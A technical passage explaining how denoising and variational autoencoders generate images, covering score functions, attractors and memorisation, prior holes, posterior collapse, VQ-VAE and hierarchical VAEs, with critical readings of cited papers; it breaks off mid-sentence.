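Another approach is to start from a noise image, encode and decode it, and feed the result back in. This doesn't change the image if the autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly. For example, if the data and the code are both single numbers, an autoencoder can learn to copy its input, so an input of 5 is still 5 after ten passes. Repeated passes can improve an image only if training makes the network move implausible inputs towards plausible ones.

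### What a denoising autoencoder learns

Training an autoencoder to remove noise has this effect. Nguyen and colleagues relied on it when they estimated the score function from a denoising autoencoder's corrections, and the relation follows from the training objective. With normal noise ε of variance σ², the autoencoder's reconstruction function r minimises

average of ‖r(x + ε) − x‖²

As in a diffusion model, the best answer for a noisy input u is the probability-weighted average of the clean examples that could have led to it. Writing φ for the density of the noise and p for that of the data, this is

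r(u) = ∫ x p(x) φ(u − x) dx / p_σ(u), where p_σ(u) = ∫ p(x) φ(u − x) dx

Here p_σ is the density of the noisy data. The gradient of φ(u − x) with respect to u is φ(u − x)(x − u)/σ², so

∇p_σ(u) = ∫ p(x) φ(u − x) (x − u)/σ² dx = p_σ(u) (r(u) − u)/σ²

Dividing by p_σ(u) gives

r(u) − u = σ² ∇ log p_σ(u)

The denoiser's correction is therefore the score function of the noisy data, multiplied by the noise variance. As the noise shrinks, p_σ approaches p, which gives the approximation that Nguyen and colleagues used. Alain and Bengio (2012) proved this small-noise result in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, without assuming a particular form of network. According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), Vincent gave the first such interpretation in 2011.

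Alain and Bengio also showed that one can replace the noise with a penalty on how strongly the reconstruction responds to its input:

average of [ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖² ]

The first term favours copying the input, and the second favours a constant output. Balancing the two keeps the differences that are common in the data and suppresses the others, which moves unusual inputs towards the data.

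Their result showed that a low reconstruction error does not necessarily indicate a probable input, contrary to an earlier idea. The error ‖r(x) − x‖ is proportional to the length of the score, which is zero at a peak of the density but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. A point halfway between two clusters can therefore have no reconstruction error and still be very improbable. Training can make the error behave like an energy. Zeng (2023) did this in *How to Construct Energy for Images?* by lowering the error on real images and raising it on generated ones.

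### Repeated passes need fresh noise

Suppose the data follow N(0, 1) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noisy data then have variance 1.25 and score −u/1.25, so the best denoiser is

r(u) = u − 0.25u/1.25 = 0.8u

Ten passes multiply the input by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so an input of 5 becomes 0.54. With more passes, every starting point converges to 0, the mode, so sampling requires fresh noise at each step, as in Langevin dynamics. The amount and timing of the noise determine how widely the results spread.

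| Repeated step | Long-run standard deviation (correct value: 1) |
|---|---|
| Denoise | 0 |
| Add noise of standard deviation 0.5, then denoise | 0.67 |
| Denoise, then add noise of standard deviation 0.71 (Langevin dynamics with η = 0.25) | 1.18 |
| Add noise of 0.5, denoise, then add noise of 0.45 | 1 |

The second method gives too little variety because the denoiser returns the average of the possible clean values, which have a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The last method restores this spread, which amounts to drawing one of the possible clean values at random. Langevin dynamics gives too much variety here because its steps are large and it uses the score of the noisy data.

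Alain and Bengio instead used Metropolis–Hastings, the accept-or-reject rule that Goyal and colleagues later applied to BERT. They estimated the change in energy between two points by adding up the denoiser's corrections along the line between them. On artificial data lying along a curve in ten dimensions, the samples closely matched the original data.

They also found that the noise level in training is hard to choose. Too much noise blurs the density the network learns. With too little, the network isn't trained on inputs far from the data, and its corrections there can create false peaks, which is a particular problem when starting from pure noise. Diffusion models largely avoid this by learning to denoise at many noise levels.

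### Faces from noise

In *On denoising autoencoders trained to minimise binary cross-entropy*, Creswell, Arulkumaran and Bharath (2017) trained a variational and an adversarial autoencoder to remove noise from photographs of faces. The photographs were 64 by 64 pixels and came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. They then repeatedly passed images of random noise, with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, through the networks. The images began to look like faces after a few passes and were clearly recognisable as faces after 10 and 20.

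Creswell and colleagues trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5, which is large for pixels between 0 and 1. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the starting images may not have been very unusual for these networks. They also normalised the networks' inner values using the current batch of images, partly to help with unfamiliar inputs.

In another test, Creswell and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 before every pass. The person's identity, pose or gender could then change during a run. This method, the second in the table, gives too little variety in the simple example. But they wanted each run to reach one highly probable image, not to reproduce the whole distribution, and relied on different starting points for variety. Earlier chains that moved between different kinds of image had often produced nonsense in between.

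Repeated passes also improved faces that the decoders had produced from random codes, especially the worst ones. The evidence is example pictures, without FIDs or human ratings. There was also no test of the same networks trained without noise, so it is unclear how much the denoising contributed. Sphere Encoder, a recent autoencoder for generating images, also uses repeated passes.

### When the attractors are training images

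Repeated passes can also lead to stored copies of the training data. A fixed point is an input that the network returns unchanged. It is an attractor if repeated passes move nearby inputs towards it. This happens if every eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) at that point has an absolute value below 1.

The best denoiser for a finite training set shows how noise affects this. If the training set consists of the two numbers −1 and +1, the denoiser is

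r(u) = tanh(u/σ²)

With σ = 0.5, an input of 0.1 goes to 0.38, then 0.91, then 0.999, ending almost exactly at the training example +1. With σ = 1.5, even an input of 1 goes to 0.42, then 0.18, and eventually to 0, the average of the two examples. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) describes the same pattern for any training set. At low noise every example is an attractor, at intermediate noise there are attractors for groups of similar examples, and at high noise only one attractor remains, near the mean.

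Trained networks do not match this ideal exactly. López Amado and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with some images repeated between 2 and 800 times. They applied the denoiser to its own output 50 times at a fixed noise level, and found the highest level at which an image stayed close to its original form. The median was 0.14 for images that appeared once and at least 1.04 for those that appeared eight times or more. In a model trained without the repetitions, the values for the same images were only 0.12 to 0.27, so the repetition caused the difference.

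An ordinary autoencoder can memorise too, if it has far more weights than it needs. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer network to reproduce 500 ImageNet pictures with an error below 10⁻⁸. All 500 became attractors. The researchers then applied the network repeatedly, starting from 20,000 noise images and 40,000 unfamiliar photographs, and every run whose end point they checked led to a training picture rather than a new image.

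Perfect reconstruction alone doesn't explain this, since a network that copies every input also reproduces the training pictures but doesn't pull other inputs toward them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that for a single training example, infinitely many settings of the weights reproduce it without making it an attractor, but gradient descent tends to find settings that do make it one. The researchers could calculate the outcome for one example and a special choice of initial weights. In one case, the largest eigenvalue was 0.263, so each pass removes about three quarters of a small deviation.

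They did not prove the result for several examples, and some of their other networks had attractors that were not training images. A separate paper, *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020), gives theoretical support for the effect in one type of shallow network.

### A vector field over the codes

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, extended this approach from memorising networks to autoencoders in general. They start from a code, decode it and encode the result:

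f(z) = E(D(z))

The difference f(z) − z is an arrow from each code z to the next code, f(z), and these arrows form what is called the latent vector field. Following them requires no extra training.

The arrows lead to a fixed point if f is a contraction, which means that it brings any two codes closer together:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ C ‖a − b‖, with C < 1

The denoiser 0.8u is a contraction with C = 0.8. Fumero and colleagues argue that common training methods make f contract at least near the training data. Weight decay penalises large weights, a small code limits how many directions of variation f can preserve, and training on noisy or partly hidden images tends to make the network less sensitive to those changes. Even before training, 12 standard vision networks reduced the variance of random inputs. The number of attractors can grow during training, as it did in an autoencoder for handwritten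 digits that began with one and gradually developed many.

Their Theorem 1 states that the arrows are locally proportional to the score function of the codes. If this held for ordinary autoencoders, one could build a sampler from any of them by adding noise. The theorem assumes that:

- the codes have a smooth density q
- f is a contraction on a convex region that contains all its fixed points
- training has minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the Jacobian of f
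- the density q is concentrated on the fixed points

These assumptions conflict. A contraction cannot have two fixed points in the region, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. All the codes would then lie at a single point and could not have a smooth density.

The proof also shows less than the theorem states. Its main step shows that the arrow and the score have a positive inner product, which means only that the arrow points uphill. The arrow could still be almost at right angles to the score or have the wrong length. This matters for a sampler because Langevin dynamics needs the score itself to balance the noise. Alain and Bengio's result provides the score, but only for autoencoders trained with noise or an equivalent penalty.

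The arrows still contain information about the data. Fumero and colleagues used a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet and measured how far an image's path stayed from the attractors of training images. Ranking by this measure correctly rated a random ImageNet photograph as more familiar than one from SUN397, a collection of scenes, 91% of the time. Ranking by reconstruction error was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, which fits Alain and Bengio's warning about reconstruction error.

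### Memorisation with small codes

Fumero and colleagues also trained 30 autoencoders on three sets of small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They followed the arrows from the codes of training images to attractors, decoded the attractors, and compared each decoded image with the most similar training image. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. With larger codes, the resemblance weakened and the reconstructions improved.

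This result seems to contradict the finding by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that networks with too much capacity memorise. Fumero and colleagues explain that a small code restricts the network so much that it can preserve only a few images. They also found the more familiar kind of memorisation when they trained on fewer images. But they measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which can be high for a blurry average of many similar pictures. So the small-code result is weaker evidence of copying than the nearly exact matches that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found.

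### Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without data

Stable Diffusion generates images by running a diffusion model on the codes of an autoencoder. Fumero and colleagues tested what they could learn from this autoencoder alone, without any images. They drew 4,096 codes from a standard normal distribution and followed the arrows from each to an attractor.

They then took 500 images from each of six datasets, including photographs, satellite images and microscope images of tissue, approximated each image's code by a weighted sum of a few attractors, and decoded the result. On all six datasets, the error was lower than with the same number of random, mutually perpendicular codes. The attractors evidently reflect something the autoencoder has learned about images, but random codes are an easy baseline to beat. Neighbouring parts of an image tend to have similar codes, so a standard set of smooth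 patterns might also have done better than random codes.

When decoded by themselves, the attractors showed textures and geometric patterns, not recognisable objects or scenes. The autoencoder can turn noise into useful parts of a picture, but the diffusion model has to arrange them.

Applying the same idea to a complete diffusion model requires choosing how much noise to add before each round. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that adding the full amount erases the previous image, so each round just produces a new sample. With partial noise, repeated rounds can lead to memorised images. Moderate amounts uncovered logos and website templates, while larger amounts uncovered more complex pictures.

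### Noise for another generator

An autoencoder can also process the noise for a separate generator. In *Generative Adversarial Networks with Decoder-Encoder Output Noise* (2018), Zhong, Gao and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on a set of images and then reversed the order of its parts. A normal random code goes through the decoder and then the encoder, and the resulting code goes into a GAN's generator, which makes the final picture. They reasoned that ordinary noise includes codes unsuitable for making images, and that the extra pass would replace them with codes reflecting the training data.

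Zhong and colleagues report faster training and better pictures. Processing the noise adds no randomness, since the old code fully determines the new one, but it gives the generator several layers already trained on the images. They also changed the GAN's loss to make the inner features of generated and real pictures more alike, so comparing their complete system with an ordinary GAN does not isolate the effect of the processed noise.

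## How does a variational autoencoder generate, and where does it fail?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder trained so that its decoder can also handle random codes. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) introduced it independently. An ordinary autoencoder usually decodes random codes badly because its training doesn't constrain where codes lie. A VAE's encoder maps each input to a distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training penalises distributions that differ from a known prior, usually the standard normal distribution.

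### The evidence lower bound

The model assumes that each picture x arises in two steps. One draws a code z from the prior p(z), then draws the picture from a distribution p(x | z) that the decoder computes. The probability of a picture is therefore

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Training should make this integral large for real pictures. However, a random code almost never decodes to something close to a particular photograph x, so estimating the integral from random codes would take far too many draws. The encoder instead gives a distribution that favors codes likely to decode to something close to x. For each number in the code, it outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which together define a normal distribution q(z | x).

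Let p(z | x) be the true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x. For every z, p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z | x), and averaging over codes drawn from q gives

log p(x) = average of log [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) )

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right cannot exceed log p(x). This term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since p(x, z) = p(x | z) p(z), it splits into two parts:

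ELBO = average of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part is higher when reconstructions are better. If the decoder outputs a mean D(z) for the pixels and assumes a fixed variance v around it, this part equals −‖x − D(z)‖² / 2v plus a constant, so maximising it means minimising the squared error. The second part is the penalty on the clouds. A smaller v gives reconstruction errors more weight relative to the penalty. Many researchers also multiply the penalty by a weight β, which has the same effect on the balance as multiplying v by β.

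For one number in the code, the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The shifted mean accounts for 0.5 nats and the narrow spread for 0.32. The penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the encoder cannot give exact codes. Multiplying every code by 1,000 would make the penalty extremely large, though it need not raise an ordinary autoencoder's loss.

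### Training and sampling

To adjust the encoder, training has to know how the reconstruction would change if μ or σ changed slightly. One cannot differentiate a random draw directly, so Kingma and Welling rewrote it as

z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

This is the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the network's weights. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 changes z by 0.01ε.

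An older method multiplies the result of each draw by the gradient of log q, but Kingma and Welling considered its estimates too variable to be practical. Suppose z follows N(μ, 1) and we want to know how fast the average of z² changes with μ at μ = 1. The reparameterization trick and the older method both give the correct answer, 2, on average, but the variance of an estimate from a single draw is 4 with the trick and 30 with the older method.

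One round of training has four steps:

1. Compute μ(x) and σ(x) for a batch of examples.
2. Draw one ε for each number in each code, and form z.
3. Decode z, measure the reconstruction error, and add the penalty.
4. Update the encoder and the decoder together to lower the total.

Kingma and Welling found that one draw of z per training example was enough with batches of 100. To generate a picture, one draws z from the standard normal distribution and decodes it, without using the encoder. Strictly, one should also add noise of variance v to each pixel, but people usually show D(z) itself. The version by Rezende and colleagues has several layers of codes, where each layer transforms the one above and adds fresh noise. Later deep hierarchical VAEs extended this design.

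### Two pictures and one code number

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, solved a small case that shows how several of the VAE's failures are related. The data consist of two equally common pictures, a₁ and a₂, and the code is a single number. The encoder gives the first picture codes from N(m, σ²) and the second codes from N(−m, σ²). The decoder with the lowest squared error returns a weighted average of the two:

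D(z) = r(z) a₁ + (1 − r(z)) a₂, where r(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mz/σ²))

Here r(z) is the probability that code z came from the first picture. At the optimum, m² + σ² = 1, because otherwise rescaling the codes could lower the penalty without changing any reconstruction. That leaves only σ to choose.

| σ | m | Penalty (nats) | Weight of the right picture at the centre of its codes | Prior density at z = 0, divided by the density of the codes in use |
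|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 99.8% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.61 | nearly 100% | about 33,000 |

With σ = 1, the code contains no information. With σ = 0.8, every reconstruction is a visible blend. With σ = 0.2, the reconstructions are nearly perfect, but sampling from the prior often gives codes that the encoder almost never produces.

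Training settles on a σ that depends on how much the pictures differ compared with v. For two 32 by 32 colour photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3, and a decoder with a standard deviation of 0.04 (about ten of the 255 brightness steps), Kalinin's formula gives a σ of about 0.2. In this example, an accurate decoder therefore leads to gaps between the codes. A real dataset has many pictures, and their codes can fill some of the gaps.

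### Blur

Squared error blurs a VAE's pictures for the same reason that it blurred the pictures Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded from AlexNet's features. The output with the lowest squared error is the average of the pictures that share a code, so a pixel that is 0 in half of them and 1 in the other half becomes mid-grey (0.5). Pictures can share a code in a VAE because the code may be too short to record a detail, and because the noise in the codes makes those of similar pictures overlap, as in the second row of the table.

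Drawing the pixels at random instead of showing their average doesn't remove the blur, because the usual decoder treats pixels as independent given the code. If two neighbouring pixels are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, independent draws match only half the time. Texture consists largely of such dependencies, so the result is a blurry picture with grain on top.

Squared error is also a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Lamb, Dumoulin and Courville (2016), in *Discriminative Regularization for Generative Models*, note that shifting a picture by a few pixels can greatly increase the squared error even if people hardly notice the shift. They added terms to the VAE's loss that compare the original and the reconstruction in the hidden layers of a trained classifier, so the classifier influences which details the VAE keeps. On CIFAR-10, the samples often showed more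 coherent objects, but the textures were usually muddled. On photographs of faces, the reconstructions kept identity, gender and expression much better, but the backgrounds did not improve. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's labels, which all described faces.

Blur is still a problem. *Sphere Encoder 2* (Yue, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the blur in an earlier autoencoder, which generates pictures from random points on a sphere, to a pixel loss.

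### Gaps between the codes

During training, the decoder sees codes from the aggregated posterior, which is the mixture of the clouds of all training examples:

q(z) = average over training examples x of q(z | x)

During generation, the decoder receives codes from the prior p(z) instead of from the encoder. In the last row of the table, q(z) has two narrow peaks. About 30% of draws from the prior land between −0.38 and 0.38, a range that contains only about 0.1% of the encoder's codes. Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, call such a region a prior hole.

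A code from a hole doesn't always decode to a blend of pictures. The ideal decoder in the example switches between pictures so quickly that it gives one picture at least 90% of the weight for about 96% of codes drawn from the prior. But a real decoder gets almost no training on codes from a hole, so its output for them depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned elsewhere.

The VAE's penalty does include the mismatch, but combined with something the decoder needs. Averaged over the data, it splits into

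average of KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information a code carries about its input. In the last row, the penalty of 1.61 nats consists of 0.69 nats of information, just enough to tell two pictures apart, and 0.92 nats of mismatch. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, stresses that training does not separate the two terms, so pressure to reduce the mismatch can also remove information. Raising β has the same drawback. According to *CoVAE* (2025), it is hard to find a value of β that both matches the prior and gives good pictures.

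Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that for some data the normal clouds may average to the prior only if every cloud equals the prior. The two-picture case is an example, because two different bell curves never average to a single bell curve. Checking the mean and variance of the codes wouldn't reveal the mismatch, since the condition m² + σ² = 1 makes them 0 and 1, the same as the prior's. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) calls the mixture that can result "holey".

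### Fitting a prior to the codes

In the formula above, only the mismatch term depends on the prior, and it is zero when p(z) = q(z). The best prior for a trained encoder is therefore its aggregated posterior, q(z). To sample from it approximately, one can encode the training set, fit a density to the codes, and draw new codes from that density. This also works for a plain autoencoder, whose training involves no prior.

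A common choice is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several normal distributions. To sample from it, one picks a component at random and draws a code from that component. In the two-picture example, two components would reproduce q(z) exactly. But the density can also be too flexible. With one very narrow component for each training example, the model would only reproduce the training pictures.

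Other methods use a neural network for the density. A two-stage VAE trains a second VAE on the first one's codes. VampPrior uses a mixture of the encoder's own clouds. Dutta and colleagues multiply the normal prior by a learned factor:

p(z) = exp(−f(z)) N(z; 0, I) / Z

In this method, called EVaLP, the network f learns to give high energy to the holes, and a second network learns to turn normal noise into codes that follow the new prior. Training it amounts to training a GAN on codes instead of pictures. Stable Diffusion uses the same two-stage approach with a diffusion model.

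Dutta and colleagues list FIDs that show how much a better prior can help. They took the second, third and fourth rows from an earlier paper, so comparisons between those rows and the others are less reliable.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Faces (CelebA) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 19.34 | 48.73 | 108.6 |
| Two-stage VAE | 18.81 | 49.70 | 109.77 |
| Regularised autoencoder, one normal distribution fitted to the codes | 22.22 | 51.13 | 80.80 |
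| Regularised autoencoder, Gaussian mixture fitted to the codes | 8.69 | 47.97 | 74.16 |
| VAE with EVaLP | 9.21 | 38.96 | 77.17 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the density fitted to the codes. The mixture cut the FID for digits by more than half but helped much less with CIFAR-10. EVaLP also keeps the first-stage VAE unchanged and replaces only its prior, which lowered the CIFAR-10 FID from 108.6 to 77.17. That is still far worse than JEM's 38.4 or the diffusion model EDM's 1.79.

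*CoVAE* attributes the poor samples of VAEs mostly to prior holes. These results suggest that holes matter, but they don't show that holes are the main cause when the data are photographs. The remaining distance could come from blurry decoding or from an imperfect fit to the codes. The FID of the reconstructions would help separate these two causes, because it measures how well the decoder works on codes that come from real pictures.

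One can instead move the codes towards the prior. An adversarial autoencoder trains a second network to distinguish the encoder's codes from draws from the prior, and trains the encoder to make them hard to tell apart. InfoVAE weights the mutual information between data and codes separately from the mismatch between codes and prior, so it can penalise the mismatch more strongly.

### When the decoder ignores the code

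In the first row of the two-picture table, the encoder gives both pictures the same cloud, which is identical to the prior. The penalty is zero, and the decoder always returns the average picture. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and it can affect a whole code or only some of its numbers.

The calculation for small separations shows why this can be the best solution. Moving the clouds apart to ±m adds about m²/2 nats to the loss, while the more accurate reconstruction reduces it by about m² ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / 8v. Separation therefore lowers the total loss only if ‖a₁ − a₂‖² is greater than 4v, meaning that the pictures differ enough relative to the noise the decoder assumes.

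Li and colleagues found a similar rule for VAEs with normally distributed pixels and codes. Collapse occurs if

βv > largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix

The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. For two pictures it is ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / 4, so with β = 1 the rule agrees with Kalinin's threshold. Li and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, and the penalty reached zero close to v = 1, as predicted. They also used CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to greyscale and reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, for which the predicted threshold was 23.78. In a third test they varied β, using a convolutional network and pictures of clothing. The predicted threshold was 22.15, and the results again agreed well with it.

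Their proof covers only small changes around the collapsed solution and assumes normally distributed data. It shows when training can escape from collapse by small steps, but not whether a better solution exists further away. Kalinin found that one can exist when the classes are not equally common, so a VAE may then stay collapsed even though separating the classes would give a lower loss.

The rule also doesn't cover decoders that can model the dependencies between pixels. For example, a PixelCNN decoder predicts each pixel from the code and all the pixels before it. It might learn the distribution of pictures without using the code. Any information in the code would then add to the penalty without improving the likelihood, so using such a decoder to reduce blur can cause collapse.

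Collapse can also reinforce itself during training. The penalty pulls each σ towards 1. As σ grows, the code becomes noisier and the decoder relies on it less, which weakens the gradient that keeps σ small. If the codes match the prior overall, each number in the code contains roughly −log σ nats of information, which is 0.69 at σ = 0.5 and 0.11 at σ = 0.9.

Demisse trained a VAE with a PixelCNN decoder on CIFAR-10 and found that 378 of the 512 numbers in the code had collapsed. The proposed λ-VAE reduces the noise that the decoder receives:

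z = μ + σ^λ ε, with λ ≥ 1

The penalty still uses the original σ. With σ = 0.9 and λ = 5, for example, the decoder gets noise with a standard deviation of only 0.59. None of the numbers in λ-VAE's code collapsed, yet it scored 3.494 bits per pixel value, nearly the same as the ordinary VAE's 3.518. A good likelihood therefore doesn't show that a VAE uses its code. λ-VAE's slightly better score means little, because its training objective is no longer a true lower bound when the noise and the penalty use different distributions.

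Other, simpler remedies include lowering β, or starting with a small penalty and increasing it gradually. The free bits method sets a minimum penalty for each code number, so reducing the number's information below that level doesn't lower the penalty. But some collapse is harmless. If a code has more numbers than are needed to represent the data, the spare ones can match the prior and the decoder can ignore them. This fits Kingma and Welling's finding that extra code numbers did not cause overfitting.

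### Discrete codes

The vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), introduced in 2017, removes the penalty's tendency to cause collapse. Wojnar (2024) describes how it works in *Applying generative neural networks for fast simulations of the ALICE (CERN) experiment*. The encoder outputs a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. The decoder receives only these entries.

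Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the choice the same. Training therefore copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. With E(x) for the encoder's output at one position, the loss is

‖x − D(e)‖² + ‖sg[E(x)] − e‖² + γ ‖E(x) − sg[e]‖²

where sg means that training treats the value in brackets as a constant. The second term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry.

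The encoder picks one codebook entry with certainty, while the training prior gives each of the K entries a probability of 1/K. The divergence between the two is log K at every position, whatever the picture, which is 6.24 nats for 512 entries. Because this penalty is constant, the encoder can't reduce it by making its codes less informative. However, the encoder can still fail in a related way, by using only a small part of the codebook.

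The uniform prior is useless for generation. An 8 by 8 grid with 512 possible entries at each position has about 10¹⁷³ combinations, and almost none of them resemble the code of a photograph. Generation therefore needs a second model, trained after the autoencoder to predict each entry from the earlier ones. The original VQ-VAE used a PixelCNN for this, and later systems used transformers. The second model learns which arrangements of entries are plausible, and the decoder supplies the details that belong to each arrangement.

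VQ-VAE alone does not remove blur, because it can still use squared error as its reconstruction loss. In 2021, VQ-GAN added a GAN loss and a loss that compares network features of the original and reconstructed pictures. Yue and colleagues describe a general move to such two-stage systems, in which the autoencoder only compresses pictures and another model generates the codes.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar pictures

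A VAE's lower bound also estimates how probable a picture is, but using such estimates to recognise unfamiliar data can fail badly. Glow gave house numbers a higher density than its own training photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues reported the same failure for VAEs and PixelCNNs, so the problem is not specific to one type of model.

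Glow and similar models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign high density to images of house numbers, an effect that has been traced partly to variance. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution, where the density is high.

In a VAE, the reconstruction term can have a similar effect. Suppose the decoder assumes a standard deviation of 0.1, and its typical error per pixel value is 0.1 for the training photographs but 0.05 for a smoother, unfamiliar picture. The smoother picture gains (0.01 − 0.0025) / 0.02, or 0.375 nats, per pixel value, which is 1,152 nats over the 3,072 values of a small colour picture. For the penalty to cancel this gain, the mean of the picture's code would have to lie about 48 units from the origin. Prior draws for a code of 128 numbers typically lie about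 11 units away.

Because a typical draw differs from the densest point, one remedy is to treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues did this by testing whether the likelihood was close to its usual value for training data. This test can still miss unfamiliar pictures whose likelihood is normal.

### What a good reconstruction implies about samples

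If the aggregated posterior equals the prior, decoding codes drawn from the prior produces the same distribution of pictures as encoding real examples and decoding the noisy codes. The quality of reconstructions made from noisy codes then predicts the quality of samples. Many published reconstructions decode the mean μ instead, which makes them look better than typical samples.

Unless the codes of real pictures match the prior, good reconstructions show only that the decoder works for those codes. Demisse's results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, show that reconstruction can improve while generation gets worse. Reducing the code noise more strongly gave sharper reconstructions and improved λ-VAE's score from 0.204 to 0.189 bits per pixel. But the codes moved away from the prior, so characters decoded from random codes became less coherent, and the score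 for 256 of them fell from −1776 to −2167 (higher is better).

A VAE that reconstructs poorly usually generates poorly too, since a decoder that produces blurry pictures from the codes of real pictures is unlikely to produce sharp ones from random codes. The exception is a collapsed VAE with a powerful decoder. The decoder has learned to generate without the code, so a reconstruction can be a plausible picture even though it may be unrelated to the original.

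## Can an autoencoder produce sharp images without a second model?

Some researchers have tried to improve the autoencoder until it can produce sharp images by decoding random codes, without a second model to generate the codes.

### Deeper codes

A hierarchical VAE divides the code into groups and lets the prior for each group depend on the groups before it:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) … p(z_L | z₁, …, z_{L−1})

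Each factor is a simple normal distribution, but together they can form a complicated prior, which the model learns along with the decoder. *NVAE* (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020) used 36 groups for photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The first groups were grids of 8 by 8 positions and the last were 128 by 128. To keep training stable, the encoder output its means and standard deviations relative to those of the prior, so that its distributions moved with the prior. The example faces are convincing, but the paper lowered the prior's standard deviations to produce them, which often makes samples better but less varied.

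Child (2020), in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, explained why depth helps. A VAE can imitate a PixelCNN if its encoder copies one pixel value into each layer and its prior predicts each value from the earlier ones. This takes 3,072 layers for a 32 by 32 colour picture. Far fewer layers are enough if many details are independent once the layout is known, because one layer can then produce them all at once. Child tested this with a network of 41 million parameters, changing only how many of its layers could depend on one another. As that number rose from 3 to 48, the loss on small ImageNet pictures fell from 4.30 to 3.95 bits per pixel value. A larger model with 78 layers reached 3.80, slightly better than a PixelCNN, and generated each picture in a single pass.

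But samples from such models look worse than their likelihoods suggest. *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022) attributes this to the models' emphasis on imperceptible detail. At 3.80 bits per value, a 32 by 32 picture takes about 11,700 bits, so a model that needed 100 extra bits because it captured the layout poorly would score less than 1% worse. In Child's model of faces, less than 1% of the numbers in the code determined almost all of the overall appearance.

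### Blurred features instead of blurred pixels

Another approach is to change the loss. In 2016, Lamb and colleagues added a comparison of classifier features to a VAE's loss and called the method discriminative regularisation. The images became clearer, but pixel likelihood got worse, and unnatural patterns appeared in the backgrounds of faces and in nearly all the CIFAR-10 samples.

They suspected that the VAE was now averaging features as it had averaged pixels. To check, they trained an ordinary autoencoder to match deliberately blurred features from the classifier's first two layers. Its reconstructions showed similar patterns, whereas matching the unblurred features gave excellent reconstructions. The average of several pictures' features may not match the features of any natural picture.

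### Codes on a sphere

In February 2026, Yue, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder*, returned to the idea of decoding a random point directly. Their encoder turns a picture into a vector of L numbers and rescales it to length √L, which places every code on a sphere. For ImageNet, L was 65,536. Training adds noise and rescales the result:

v_noisy = f(v + σe)

Here v is the code, e is standard normal noise and f is the rescaling. In so many dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to v and nearly the same length, so the noise rotates the code by an angle α, where tan α ≈ σ.

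The decoder has to recover the picture from the noisy code, which is easier if the noisy codes of different pictures don't overlap. Because the codes can't move outwards, they spread over the sphere. This is meant to avoid the VAE's conflict between matching the prior and keeping information. Training combines three losses:

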